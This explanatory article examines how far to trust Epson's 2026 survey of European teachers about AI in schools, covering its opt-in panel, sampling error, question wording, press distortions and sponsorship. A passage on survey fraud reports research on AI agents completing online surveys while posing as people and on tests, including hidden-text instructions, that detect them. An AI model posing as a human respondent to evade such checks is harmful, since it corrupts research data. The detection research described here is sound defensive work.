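# Epson's 2026 survey of European teachers on AI in the classroom: what it found and how far to trust it

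## What the survey found

Educate to Empower 2026 is a study of what teachers, trainee teachers, older students and school technology managers in six European countries think about technology in schools. Epson, which makes printers and projectors, commissioned the research and published the first results on 9 September 2026. The headline finding was that 80% of teachers worry that artificial intelligence (AI) is entering the classroom faster than schools can manage. That figure and eight others come from Epson's press release, *80 per cent of teachers worry AI is entering the classroom*.

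Epson belongs to a worldwide group, led by the Japanese company Seiko Epson, that has annual sales of more than 1.4 trillion yen. Schools buy its classroom projectors and office printers, so it has a commercial interest in how they spend their money. Over three days in August 2026, Epson published articles about three schools that use its products. One had its projectors, one had switched to its inkjet printers, and one was saving energy with its large multifunction machines.

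The polling firm Focaldata did the fieldwork online in July and August 2026. Epson had hired it before for surveys on other subjects. Installation International's *Fixed displays restricting classroom freedom research finds* covered one of more than 1,600 European teachers, 81% of whom wanted more freedom to move around the room while presenting. The trade title Print in the Channel covered another, which asked 4,239 teachers and 20,690 parents about printing and work on paper.

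Focaldata worked in the UK, France, Italy, Germany, Spain and Poland, and 3,360 people answered. They did not all take the same survey. Focaldata ran four, independently of one another:

- 1,227 teachers without responsibility for their school's IT
- 1,219 students aged 16 to 18
- 611 current or recently qualified trainee teachers
- 303 school IT managers or other people who decide on technology

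More than a quarter of the 3,360 respondents (914) were trainees or technology managers, so the common description of the group as students and teachers is wrong, or at best loose. That description also makes the headline look better supported than it is, because no percentage in the release is based on all 3,360 people. The 80% is a share of teachers. If "teachers" means the 1,227 without IT responsibility, which is the natural reading, then about 980 people expressed the worry. But Epson does not say exactly who counts as a teacher. Some of the trainees had recently qualified and could fairly call themselves teachers, and if Focaldata included all 611 trainees, the base (the group of which a percentage is a share) would be 1,838.

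### What generative AI does with an assignment

Most of the teachers' complaints involve generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or solutions on request. A student types in the assignment or photographs the worksheet, then adds instructions, such as to write 600 words on the causes of the First World War in plain language. The software has been trained on an enormous amount of text, and it builds its answer piece by piece, each time adding a likely continuation of what is already there. Newer versions can also search the web and work through a problem in stages before they answer. The answers are usually fluent but can still be wrong.

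Students copied homework from the internet long before chatbots, but Marteklas (2026), in *Uczniowie odrabiają prace domowe z AI, a nauczyciele biją na alarm*, an article for the Polish technology site CHIP, writes that copying used to take more effort. Students who took an essay from a website knew that others had probably found the same one, so they had to read it and change it. A chatbot writes a new piece within seconds, and a classmate who enters the same assignment will normally get different wording.

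The same software can also explain a theorem, test a student on vocabulary or criticise a draft the student wrote alone. Epson's figure for how often students use AI does not separate these uses from handing in an essay that AI wrote.

### The nine figures

Epson published seven percentages for teachers and two for students. The wording below stays close to the release because much of the meaning depends on small words.

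| Stated base | Share | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 80% | Worry that AI "is entering the classroom faster than schools can manage" |
| Teachers | 68% | Agree that AI has "a negative effect on learning" when students use it to complete their schoolwork |
| Teachers | 81% | Have noticed that students "sometimes believe they no longer need to learn" to spell or do basic maths, because AI can do it for them |
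| Teachers | 72% | Believe students "may be getting grades they're not entitled to" owing to AI |
| Teachers | 88% | Say students see AI as "an easy way to complete tasks without critical thinking" |
| Teachers | 82% | Would like more training in how to oversee students' use of AI |
| Teachers | 78% | Would like more training and guidance on using AI in their own work |
| Students | 76% | Expect to be able to use AI in their learning |
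| Students who expect to be able to use AI in their learning | 87% | Already use "some type of AI" for school at least once a week |

The table has no separate figures for trainees or technology managers. Epson surveyed 914 people across the two groups but did not publish separate results for either in September. It also did not publish the share of teachers who disagreed with each claim or had no view.

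The 80% figure measures how many teachers are worried. A head teacher may have good reason to care about that, but it does not show how fast AI is arriving or what schools have done about it. The 81% figure comes closest to an observation, since these teachers report having noticed something among their own students. But the claim is weak because "sometimes" sets no minimum, so a teacher who had heard one student say that spelling no longer matters could honestly agree. The figure on grades is similarly hedged, since a teacher can believe that students *may* be getting marks they have not earned without having come across a case.

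The lowest of the teachers' figures, 68%, covers only harm to learning from students using AI to complete schoolwork. A teacher who dislikes chatbot essays but approves of chatbot revision quizzes would be among the 68%, so the figure doesn't measure opposition to AI in lessons.

Comparing this figure with the 88% also shows that teachers agree with one another less than the headline suggests. If both percentages are shares of the same group of teachers, at least 20% think students see AI as a way to avoid critical thinking but did not agree that completing schoolwork with it harms learning. Epson has not published the answers that would explain this. Some of these teachers may have been undecided, and others may think students lose little by using AI for a dull worksheet.

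Of the teachers surveyed, 82% want to learn how to oversee students' use of AI, and 78% want help using it themselves. Teachers who wanted AI out of school altogether would have little reason to ask for help using it. Epson presented both figures alongside the EU's AI Act, which it interprets as requiring schools to ensure that staff have enough training for the AI tools they use.

The 87% of students who use AI for school every week is a share of the 76% who expect to be able to use AI in their learning, not of all students. That works out to about 806 of the 1,219 students surveyed, so at least 66% of them use AI for school every week. Epson gave no figure for weekly use among the remaining 24%, some of whom presumably use AI as well. If all of them used it weekly, the total would be 90%.

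Punto Informatico's *AI a scuola*, an Italian article of 14 September, nevertheless gives the 87% as though it covered all students. Marteklas's Polish article states the base correctly in the body but omits it in a subheading.

Other changes in the press affect the meaning of a finding more than its size. TechRadar's *Teachers are worried AI is taking over the classroom* (Cawley, 2026) described AI as moving "faster than they can stop it", where Epson's word was "manage". A school that manages AI has generally accepted that some of it will stay. Epson's word fits the 78% who want help using AI much better than TechRadar's does.

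The survey found that 80% of respondents worried that change is outrunning schools, but Marteklas reports that they openly admit it is. The survey also found that 82% wanted training in oversight, which Marteklas reports as wanting effective tools for monitoring students. A head teacher who relied on this second error might buy monitoring software for staff who had asked for a course.

### Results since September

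Epson said in the release that more data would follow over the coming months, and a second round of coverage began on 20 October 2026. This round focused on the balance between classroom technology and traditional teaching rather than on AI. InfoOggi's *Scuola* (2026) described the source as research that Epson had commissioned among students, teachers and school IT managers in six European countries. These results very likely come from the same summer fieldwork, because the sponsor, countries and groups match.

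*UK schools caught in a 'learning technology balance gap'* (Hale, 2026, TechRadar) reported that children in Britain were demanding more classroom technology, while digital classrooms were failing to do what they need to.

The most detailed country results found so far are Polish. Marteklas (2026), in *Więcej ekranów nie oznacza lepszych ocen* ("More screens do not mean better grades"), attributes them to the "Educate to Empower Index 2026". The claims below are translated from a journalist's paraphrase, so their exact wording is less reliable than that of the September figures.

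| Polish group | Share | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 76% | Use digital tools in almost every area of life |
| Students | 54% | Expect wide use of technology in lessons |
| School IT managers | 86% | Added new equipment to classrooms in the past year |
| Teachers | 74% | Methods for using technology well in lessons have not kept up with purchases |
| Teachers | 74% | Public money has gone mainly on devices, to the neglect of training and practical use |
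| School IT managers | 82% | Public money has gone mainly on devices, to the neglect of training and practical use |
| Teachers | 54% | Education bought new toys faster than it could learn to use them wisely |
| Teachers | 82% | Favour a balanced mix of digital and traditional methods |
| School IT managers | 92% | Favour a balanced mix of digital and traditional methods |
| Teachers | 85% | Believe a healthy balance will improve students' results |

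The 76% in the first row is unrelated to the 76% of students in all six countries who expect to use AI.

Two of the Polish claims resemble the September headline because both are about technology outpacing a school's ability to use it. Among teachers, 74% agreed with the more soberly worded claim, about methods and purchases, and 54% agreed with the one about toys. The claims are not identical in content, and the tone of the second may have put some people off. Still, a 20-point gap between such similar complaints is a reason not to assume that any similar question would have produced the 80% figure.

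The "Index" part of the name refers to a set of scores out of ten for how well schools balance new methods and old. Polish staff put the overall balance at 5. Marteklas calls this "only" 5, which implies that a higher score is better, but does not say what the two ends of the scale stand for. Three pairings have scores of their own:

- Personal screens against textbooks scored 5.0, and 70% of respondents thought that lessons make too much use of personal phones, computers and tablets.
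- Individual devices against teamwork scored 5.3, and 58% saw too much equipment that serves only solitary work.
- AI against human judgement scored 4.7, and 66% thought that teaching puts too much emphasis on AI at the expense of the teacher's oversight.

On a separate question, whether schools have enough equipment and training to support good results, teachers gave 5.2 and IT managers 5.4.

The 66% is the only Polish figure here that deals with AI directly. It points the same way as the September results, but the question was different. A teacher can think that lessons already rely too heavily on AI without having a view on how fast it is arriving, or the reverse. Slightly more respondents objected to ordinary phones, computers and tablets than to AI, even though the AI pairing had the lowest score.

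Neither Marteklas nor Punto Informatico broke the 80% down by country, and Epson's release gives no national figures or number of respondents per country. These sources therefore don't show how Polish or Italian teachers answered the September question, or whether they are more or less worried than teachers across the six countries.

A search of British, Italian, Spanish and Polish coverage up to early December 2026 found no full report, questionnaire or data tables, though they may exist. Marteklas cites Epson's Polish web page on education as the source of the October figures, and that page and Epson's press office are the places to try. The most useful details to request are the exact questions with all their answer options, the number of teachers in each country, and whether "teachers" includes the trainees.

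## Who answered and how precise the figures are

Epson says that Focaldata reached all four groups through an online panel, but does not name the panel. *AI is Passing Your Quality Checks. Now What?* (2026), a Focaldata blog post, describes the firm's usual supplier, a company that pools the members of many panels and gives Focaldata access to more than 3.5 million respondents in over 120 markets. The Epson survey was therefore almost certainly opt-in, meaning that respondents had signed up to answer surveys, usually for a reward, rather than being picked at random.

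According to the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, people come to take such surveys by clicking on ads on social media or search engines, finding websites that offer rewards, or enrolling in a panel directly. New members typically fill in a profile with their age, country and occupation. When a client wants to survey teachers, the panel company invites members who have listed teaching as their job, the pollster asks a few screening questions, and the survey closes once enough people have finished it. Respondents themselves supply almost everything the pollster knows about them.

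Teachers who join a survey panel may not be typical. Drechsler, Fössing and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to four opt-in samples in Germany and to one random sample drawn from employment records (*Project Nonprobability Sample Inference*, 2026). Between 15% and 25% of the opt-in respondents took five or more surveys a week. A teacher who takes that many may have less marking than colleagues or need the money more, and is certainly comfortable online. It is hard to guess whether such teachers worry more or less about AI.

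Even a sample with the right mix of ages and sexes may not be representative. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared a nationally representative American sample with one from Prolific, a platform where researchers recruit participants. The Prolific sample closely matched the census for age and sex, but its answers about AI differed substantially from the national sample's.

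### "Natural fallout, with no weighting applied"

At the end of its note on method, Epson describes the results as natural fallout. In market research, this usually means that the pollster set no targets for the make-up of the sample and accepted whatever mix of people responded. Focaldata presumably aimed for a certain number in each of the four groups, and it may have done the same for each country. But the phrase suggests that nobody controlled, for example, how many of the teachers worked in primary schools or taught maths.

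Pollsters usually correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting the answers. If women make up 60% of the teachers in a sample and 75% of teachers in the country, the pollster counts each woman's answer as 75/60, or 1.25 answers, and each man's as 25/40, or 0.625. Teacher Tapp, an app that surveys more than 10,000 teachers a day, reweights its responses, as the Chartered College of Teaching's *From novelty to normal* explains. Focaldata did not weight its responses.

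To take an invented example, suppose that Focaldata surveyed the same number of teachers in each of the six countries, and that 85% were worried in four of them and 70% in the other two. The overall figure would be (4 × 85 + 2 × 70) / 6, or 80%. But if the two countries at 70% employ half of all the teachers, the correct figure is 0.5 × 85 + 0.5 × 70, or 77.5%. If they employ only a tenth, it is 83.5%. The real countries also differ in size. Germany has more than twice as many people as Poland, so equal samples would give Polish teachers much more influence on the total than their numbers warrant.

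Some panel companies deliver a more balanced sample than others. In *Data Quality Issues With Opt-In Panels*, Raynes and Marlar describe a 2023 test in which the polling company Gallup asked six companies for 1,000 American adults each, with set proportions by age, sex, region, education and ethnicity. Before weighting, three missed most of those targets. Weighting corrected the proportions, but the same three panels also showed more signs of careless answering, which weighting can't fix.

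### The margin of error

Epson did not publish a margin of error, but anyone can work out what it would be for a random sample of the same size. For the 80% of 1,227 teachers, the steps are:

1. Multiply the share who were worried by the share who were not: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.
2. Divide by the number of teachers: 0.16 / 1,227 = 0.00013.
3. Take the square root, which gives 0.0114, or 1.14 percentage points. This is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's figure and the true one.
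4. Multiply by 1.96, because about 95 of 100 random samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. The result is 2.2 points.

So chance alone would put the true figure between about 78% and 82%. The margin depends heavily on how many people are in the base:

| Base | People | Margin on 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers without IT responsibility | 1,227 | ±2.2 points |
| The same teachers plus all the trainees | 1,838 | ±1.8 points |
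| Teachers in one country, if each supplied a sixth | about 205 | ±5.5 points |

A comparison between two countries is even less precise, because chance affects both figures. With 205 teachers in each country, a gap of less than about 8 points could easily be due to chance.

The second row has a smaller margin of error because its base is bigger. But if the 80% figure includes the trainees, they make up a third of that base, and their opinions could hide those of working teachers. For example, if 70% of trainees and 85% of working teachers were worried, the combined figure would be 80%. Uncertainty about who is in the base could therefore matter more than the margin of error.

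The bigger problem is that the formula applies only to random samples, in which every teacher has a known chance of selection. Nobody knows how likely a given teacher was to be on Focaldata's panel, and teachers who had never signed up had no chance at all. Epson was therefore right not to report a margin of sampling error. Langer (2026), an American pollster, reminded the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) of its own position that such a margin is misleading for an opt-in sample. AAPOR's *TI Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), a list of what pollsters should publish, includes sampling error for random samples.

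Even random samples tend to have wider margins than the simple formula gives. Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), which used a randomly recruited panel, interviewed 545 American teachers and reported a margin of 5.0 points. The formula gives at most 4.2 points, when opinion splits evenly. The difference presumably comes from weighting, which makes estimates less precise, as a smaller sample would.

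Dominitz and Manski (2024) propose that pollsters report a "total margin of error" that covers every kind of error as well as chance. It builds on the mean square error, which is the square of the bias plus the square of the standard error. Suppose the teachers on the panel are 5 points more worried than teachers in general. The typical total error is then √(5² + 1.14²), or 5.1 points, nearly all of it bias. Doubling the sample would reduce it by less than a tenth of a point, so the large number of respondents in Epson's survey is less reassuring than it looks.

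### The students

The 87% figure for weekly AI use leaves out students who do not expect to be able to use AI, so the share of all students who use it every week could be between 66% and 90%. This omission creates far more uncertainty than the sample size does, since the margin of sampling error on the 66% is about 2.7 points. Epson could remove that uncertainty by publishing one more percentage.

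All the students were aged 16 to 18, whereas the teachers could have been teaching any age. Most children learn spelling and basic maths well before 16, so the student survey cannot confirm or contradict a primary teacher's report that students think they no longer need to learn them.

### What Epson has not disclosed

Epson did not give the split by country, the subjects the teachers taught or the level of school they worked in. School level is probably the most serious omission for a survey about AI, because someone who teaches history to 17-year-olds will come across chatbot-written essays much more often than someone who teaches six-year-olds to read. If most of the sample taught in secondary schools, the 80% figure describes secondary teachers better than teachers as a whole, and a primary head should be cautious about applying it to their own staff.

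There is no response rate either, though an opt-in survey rarely has a meaningful one. Drechsler and colleagues could not calculate one for any of their four opt-in samples, but their random sample had a response rate of 11.5%. Focaldata could instead report how many people started the survey and how many it excluded.

July and August were also an odd time to ask. Schools in Italy, Spain and Poland had already closed for the summer when July began, French and English schools closed during the month, and German states stagger their holidays. Most of the teachers were therefore probably answering from memory, with the end of the school year and its exams fresh in their minds. Teachers willing to fill in a survey about work during their holidays may also have stronger feelings about it than those who weren't. For many students, "at least once a week for school" must describe a habit from the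 previous term.

### How accurate opt-in panels are

Researchers test a panel by asking questions whose answers are already known from official statistics. The Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* describes a large American test with fieldwork in 2021. Across 28 such benchmarks, three opt-in samples had on average twice the error of three random ones. Rohr likewise found opt-in surveys in Germany clearly less accurate on simple percentages, the kind of result Epson published, though adjusting the samples helped somewhat.

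The newer German study shows how much samples can vary between suppliers. Drechsler and colleagues gave all four suppliers the same questionnaire and the same targets for the make-up of the sample, but the share of respondents in employment ranged from 69% to 90%. In these opt-in samples, between 10% and 24% of respondents failed an attention check that told them which answer to select, compared with 8% in the random sample. The median completion time was between 6 and 7.5 minutes in the opt-in samples and 10 minutes in the random sample.

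Opt-in surveys have done better in other studies. *Probability-Based vs. Non-Probability Online Panel Surveys* compares two Austrian election surveys, one random and one opt-in, and both came close to the official benchmarks. The opt-in survey was somewhat better at reaching people who had not voted. Dutwin (2025), who runs a random-sample panel in the United States and so competes with opt-in suppliers, accepts that opt-in estimates are often close to the benchmarks for a whole country. They become less stable for particular groups, such as teachers.

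Random surveys also have uneven participation. In the German one, people with university degrees were about 15 percentage points more likely to take part than people with no qualifications. It also took 69 days, while the opt-in suppliers took between seven and 20. Cost is a weaker argument for opt-in samples than many buyers assume. Two of the four cost less per interview than the cheapest version of the random survey, but one cost more than the most expensive version.

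Epson had fairly good reasons to use a panel. No single list of teachers covers all six countries, and a random survey would have needed separate arrangements in each. In the Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the future of polling, published in May 2026, Courtney Kennedy, the center's vice president of methods, says opt-in and random polls may give similar results when they measure what all adults think on a given topic. She considers figures for young adults and for rare behaviour riskier. Worry about AI is a common opinion, so measuring it is one of the safer uses of an opt-in poll, although Kennedy was talking about the general public and not a single profession.

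### False and automated answers

Opt-in panels attract people who lie for the rewards. Kennedy gives the hypothetical example of someone with five automated accounts, each completing 200 surveys a day at $1 a survey, who would make $30,000 a month. A fraudster can qualify for a survey of teachers just by claiming to be a teacher.

In November 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 11,114 American adults from an online marketplace for respondents, to see how many were bogus. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports that 10% claimed to have visited the International Space Station. In all, 18% answered yes to at least one of four questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. A commercial screening system flagged nearly half the sample, but some of those people will have been genuine. Both methods improved the data, but neither fully fixed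 it.

Mercer also notes that the most common checks, which look for people who finish too fast or keep choosing the same answer, miss most bogus respondents. Focaldata uses both, along with checks on location and consistency, manual review and extra tests that vary between surveys. It says it removes 35% to 40% of respondents on quality grounds, against an industry average of around 10%. Those figures come from a post promoting its services, but a firm that removes that many people is at least trying to find bogus respondents. Epson says only that the results followed "data quality checks", without listing them or saying how many people were removed.

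Strict checks can also distort a sample. Focaldata found that graduates were overrepresented among the people its checks flagged in Britain. Nearly all teachers are graduates, so some of the people it rejected may have been real teachers.

AI has made survey fraud easier, though researchers disagree about how common it is. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests for AI agents, programs that can complete a survey by themselves. The five tests that worked best relied on signs such as unnatural typing patterns and on instructions in transparent text, which software reads but people cannot see. Only 2.4% of people who took the survey in person failed any of the five. Across seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.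 Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted in text or looked up answers.

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 study of 5,200 respondents, found far fewer agents: 1% or less on every provider except MTurk, where it was 11% to 16%. Prolific, which has an obvious interest in such a result, paid for the research, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* But the study also found that careless humans harmed data quality several times more than AI did, and that respondents from marketplaces gave worse data than those from panels run directly by one company. An aggregator like the one Focaldata describes is closer to a marketplace, so careless or dishonest humans are probably a greater worry than AI for Epson's survey.

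The checks will become less effective as agents improve. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing detectors easily spot simple use of AI but do little better than guessing against an agent that imitates a whole person. Adding clues from agents' behaviour improved detection. In Zhang and colleagues' study, an agent whose designer knew all the tests passed every one it attempted. It cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, but surveys of professionals usually pay more, so the cost is less of a deterrent here.

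False answers can ruin a finding about a small minority. In 2026 the polling firm YouGov admitted that fraudulent respondents had shifted the main result of a British survey by a few percentage points. The survey had reported a rise in monthly churchgoing from 8% to 12%, so an error of that size made up most of the rise. The same error would matter much less for a figure of 80%.

### How far off the 80% could be

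The effect of false answers depends on how many there were and what share of them were "yes". Bogus respondents tend to say yes to everything, which would push the figure up, while people clicking at random would pull it towards 50%. The table shows what share of genuine teachers would be worried in each case if the overall survey figure were 80%.

| False answers in the sample | If all of them agreed | If half of them agreed |
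|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 83% |
| 20% | 75% | 88% |

Agreement among genuine respondents would be as low as 50% only if 60% of the sample were false respondents and all of them agreed. That is very unlikely after any serious quality check.

No formula combines all these errors, so the total is a matter of judgement. Chance accounts for about 2 points and the mix of countries for perhaps another 2 or 3. False answers could add as many as 5, and relying on teachers who join panels adds an amount that nobody has measured. These errors would probably partly cancel out, so a reasonable guess for the total is 5 points in either direction, though 10 is possible. Even at 70%, a clear majority of teachers would be worried. But a gap of two or three points between this survey and another, or between the 80% and the 78% who want help with using AI themselves, means very little.

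## How the questions were worded and who paid for them

No questionnaire for the survey has been found, so the wording of Epson's release is the best guide to what teachers were asked. A press office may shorten a question, combine two answer options or turn a question into a statement, any of which can change what a percentage means. For this reason, AAPOR expects pollsters to publish the exact wording.

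Epson's *Over-use of tech is leaving gaps in learning, teachers warn*, an earlier release about paper and screens, labels most of its figures with a code such as TQ1 or PQ6, apparently the question number in the teachers' or parents' survey. The codes at least let readers tell which figures came from the same question, but the September 2026 release has none.

### The headline claim

Teachers who "worry AI is entering the classroom faster than schools can manage" must both believe that schools can't manage the pace and be worried about it. Those who disagree may think schools are coping, or may think they aren't but not mind much. The 80% figure doesn't distinguish between these two reasons for disagreeing.

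"Worry that" is also ambiguous. People can worry that something is true without being sure of it, so some of the 80% may think only that AI *might* be outpacing schools. The claim is also about schools in general. Teachers who are happy with how their own school handles AI could still worry about other schools, so the figure is a poor guide to what teachers at any one school think of their own.

Epson had already asked teachers related questions. According to Education Business' *Teachers warn students are unprepared for an AI future* (2026), 46% of teachers across Europe did not think schools were equipping students with the skills for an AI future, and 58% said the education system did not know how to prepare students for a changed job market. These results don't contradict the 80%, because the questions were about students' prospects and not the pace of change. But they make it harder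 to treat the 80% as a general judgment of how well schools are dealing with AI.

A neutral version would need two questions:

1. Which comes closest to your view of AI at your own school? It is arriving faster than the school can manage; at a pace the school can manage; more slowly than the school could manage; don't know.
2. How worried are you, if at all, about the pace at which AI is arriving at your school? Very; fairly; not very; not at all.

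The first question would measure the share of teachers who think their school can't keep up, and many readers will assume the 80% is that share.

### The other claims

The 68% figure depends on how teachers read the phrase "to complete their schoolwork". Most probably pictured a student who has a chatbot write the whole answer, but the phrase could also cover a student who asks it to explain one step of an equation.

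The "sometimes" in the 81% claim, about students who think they needn't learn to spell or do basic maths, may come from the answer options. Epson's *Powrót do podstaw* ("Back to basics", 2026), a Polish-language report on a September 2025 survey, says that 75% of teachers had noticed students "often or sometimes" using AI tools for schoolwork, so Epson had evidently added two answers together. If it did the same in the 2026 survey, the 81% includes teachers who see this attitude often, and the claim is stronger than it looks. If "sometimes" was part of the statement itself, the claim is only that teachers sometimes see this attitude.

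The "may" in the 72% claim about undeserved grades also makes it easy to agree with. Top Trade's *Didacta 2025 Epson è green supporter e presenta nuove soluzioni*, an Italian article about Epson's products, contains an even more hedged claim. It reports that 84% of teachers in Europe believe engagement and collaboration in class may be influenced, at least in part, by technology that is not entirely suitable. To disagree, a teacher would have to think that unsuitable equipment never makes any difference.

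The 88% claim comes from asking teachers how students see AI. Epson also surveyed students and could have asked them, but it has not published a comparable student figure. The word "students" is also vague, since it could mean nearly all of them or only the ones who cause trouble.

The two training figures, 82% and 78%, come from statements that mention no trade-offs. Most people will accept more training if they aren't told what they would have to give up for it. An official deciding whether to pay for a course needs to know how teachers rank it against smaller classes or more time for marking.

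The student figures are loosely worded too. The 76% who are "expecting" to be able to use AI may be predicting that schools will allow it or demanding it. "Some type of AI" could cover a translation app or the automatic summary above search results.

Sharper questions would ask about particular students and recent events:

| Epson's claim | A more neutral question |
|---|---|
| AI used to complete schoolwork has a negative effect on learning (68%) | When students ask AI to explain a topic, does this usually help their learning, harm it or make little difference? (Repeat for feedback on a draft and for whole answers.) |
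| Students sometimes believe they no longer need to learn to spell or do basic maths (81%) | How many of your students last term told you they did not need to learn to spell because of AI? |
| Students may be getting grades they're not entitled to (72%) | Last term, how many pieces of work did you mark that you believe AI had mostly written? |
| Students see AI as an easy way to avoid critical thinking (88%) | When your students use AI, do most of them check the answer or do most accept it as it is? |
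| Teachers would like more training in overseeing AI use (82%) | If your school could pay for one training day this year, which of these subjects would you choose? |

### Agreeing with whatever is on the screen

Survey respondents tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, a habit that researchers call acquiescence bias. Some agree out of politeness, and others are in a hurry and find it easier to agree than to think of objections. Epson uses the word "agree" for the 68% claim and for many results from its 2025 survey, so Focaldata probably asked teachers whether they agreed with several of the 2026 claims, perhaps including the headline.

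Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser measured the effect in an experiment described in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). They gave random groups of American adults different versions of a question about crime. Two groups were asked to agree or disagree with a statement. In one, about 60% agreed that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions. In the other, about 57% agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. When a third group had to choose between the two, about 46% chose individuals, 14 points fewer than in the first group.

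The two opposite statements also allow a rough estimate of how much acquiescence could have raised Epson's 80% headline figure. The groups were random, so they should have held much the same views, yet 60% and 57% add up to 117%. About 17% of people would therefore have agreed with whichever statement they were shown. If the same share of Epson's teachers would agree with anything, they would account for 17 of the 80 points. The other 63 points would come from the remaining 83% of teachers, an agreement rate of 76% (63/83), only 4 points below the headline.

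Teachers are probably less prone to this habit than the general public, because it is stronger among people with less education. It also tends to be stronger when an interviewer is present, and Focaldata's survey was online.

Stating the alternative can affect answers more than acquiescence does. In an experiment by the Pew Research Center, 55% of Americans agreed that the best way to ensure peace is through military strength, but only 33% chose that statement when the other option was diplomacy. Some of the 22-point gap must come from people who hadn't thought of diplomacy until they read the word. A teacher choosing between "faster than the school can manage" and "at a pace the school can manage" may likewise remember what the school has done.

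Epson's own 2025 survey contains a similar gap. In *Powrót do podstaw*, 74% of teachers consider traditional materials such as textbooks essential for a solid grounding in reading, writing and arithmetic. But in a chart in the same report, only 49% say these materials help students acquire those basic skills. Anyone who thinks textbooks are essential must also think they help, so the second figure should be the higher one. The most likely explanation is that teachers were asked to agree or disagree with the first statement, but ticked the second in a list, where they could easily overlook it.

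A balanced version of the headline question would therefore probably have produced a figure below 80%, perhaps between 65% and 78%. That range is a judgement, since nobody has tested this question with both wordings.

### Changes in translation and in the press

Epson has published only an English summary of the results, but teachers in the six countries presumably answered in six languages. "Worry" has no exact equivalent in some of those languages. A German translator could choose *befürchten*, which is close to suspecting that something bad is true, or *sich Sorgen machen*, which is closer to being troubled by it. If the translations differed in strength, the 80% figure combines answers to slightly different questions.

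The wording of one result from the 2025 survey differs between sources. IFA Magazine's *AI in schools is harming learning, teachers warn* reports that 60% of teachers believe AI is letting students "sidestep learning altogether". In the main text of Epson's Polish report, the same 60% agree that using AI for assignments makes learning less effective, which is a much milder complaint. A caption on the same page is closer to the English version.

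Journalists then made further changes to the 2026 findings. Besides TechRadar's "stop" and CHIP's monitoring tools, Marteklas made several smaller changes in the CHIP article, and most of them make the teachers sound more alarmed:

- Schoolwork became homework. Schoolwork can include tasks that students do in class under a teacher's eye, so a head who read only the Polish version might think that cutting homework would deal with the complaint.
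- A "negative effect on learning" became an exceptionally destructive one.
- An easy way to complete tasks became an easy way to pass a subject.
- The word "sometimes" disappeared from the claim about spelling and maths, which became a worrying trend.

She also writes that students are counting on being able to use AI *legally*, but Epson's release has no equivalent word. She does make clear that teachers are not asking for AI to disappear from schools, which is easy to miss in TechRadar's headline.

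### Epson's earlier surveys

Epson has been surveying teachers for years, and the results have tended to lead to something it sells.

| Fieldwork | Who answered | A main finding | What Epson recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | UK primary and secondary teachers | 40% had noticed lower scores among pupils who couldn't see the screen properly | Projectors |
| August and September 2024 | 4,239 teachers and 20,690 parents in 20 countries | 71% of teachers wanted more emphasis on paper materials | Printers |
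| September 2025 | 1,624 teachers in eight countries | 58% said using AI to complete schoolwork harms learning | Printers |
| September 2025 (same survey) | The same teachers | 67% said large-screen projectors would help students at the back see better | Projectors |
| July and August 2026 | 3,360 people in six countries | 80% of teachers worried about the pace of AI | Immersive learning, including projectors |

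Epson's release *Classroom tech is not making the grade* covers the oldest of these. Richard Wells, Epson UK's head of business sales, later dated the research to before the pandemic. In the release's full headline, Epson states as fact that poor screen visibility "is impacting student exam results", but the evidence is that 40% of teachers had noticed a connection. Nobody appears to have compared the exam results of pupils whose seats had good and poor views of the screen.

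The 2024 survey was for Epson's EcoTank printers. Print in the Channel reports that 74% of teachers thought access to a printer essential but only 12% had one in their classroom, and the article ends by recommending that readers buy an EcoTank. When Karl Angove, an Epson vice president, discussed the finding that teachers and parents wanted more paper, he said it "may seem self-serving of a printer manufacturer to say", but that the results spoke for themselves.

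A sponsor can influence a survey without changing any answers, because it decides what to ask, how to word the questions and which results to publicise. In the 2025 survey, 68% of teachers agreed that policymakers should consider printers when deciding how to improve results, but *Powrót do podstaw* has no figure for how many would choose a printer over a teaching assistant. Similarly, in Epson's *Three quarters of educators want to get more out of their technology*, 89% of educators agreed that giving students a better visual experience with projection equipment was important to them, but there is no comparison with other things they might want.

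Education Business's figures for Europe and the UK can't be compared directly. It reports that 56% of teachers across Europe had seen students' critical thinking decline, "while 79 per cent report seeing no improvement at all". These add up to more than 100%, so the 79% must include at least some of the teachers who had seen a decline, and probably all of them. For the UK, the article gives 40% reporting a decline and 34% no improvement. The 34% is smaller than the 40%, so it must leave out those who saw a decline. Counted the same way as the European figure, it would be 74%, so the UK differs very little from Europe, although comparing 34% with 79% would suggest a huge difference.

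The 2025 answers about AI have been used to market both printers and projectors. In the IFA Magazine article, Fabio Girotto of Epson Europe uses them to argue for pen, paper and printers. *Beyond the Front Row* (2026), an article by the technology reseller Misco, cites the finding that AI lets students skip parts of learning and ends with a link to Epson's projectors.

Education Perfect (2026), an education technology company, also commissioned a survey. It covered more than 300 Canadian educators, and the company announced that an overwhelming majority found keeping up with new tools stressful. A company that sells to schools gains attention from such a finding even if it never mentions a product, because newspapers like to report large numbers and teachers like to see their difficulties acknowledged.

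The best-known research on sponsorship comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Lundh and colleagues for the Cochrane health research network, found that drug and device studies paid for by the manufacturer were about 27% more likely to report favourable results than other studies. The usual checks on trial quality did not explain the difference. The 27% figure can't be applied to an opinion poll like Epson's, but a sponsor of either kind of research can choose a convenient comparison or publicise the results it likes.

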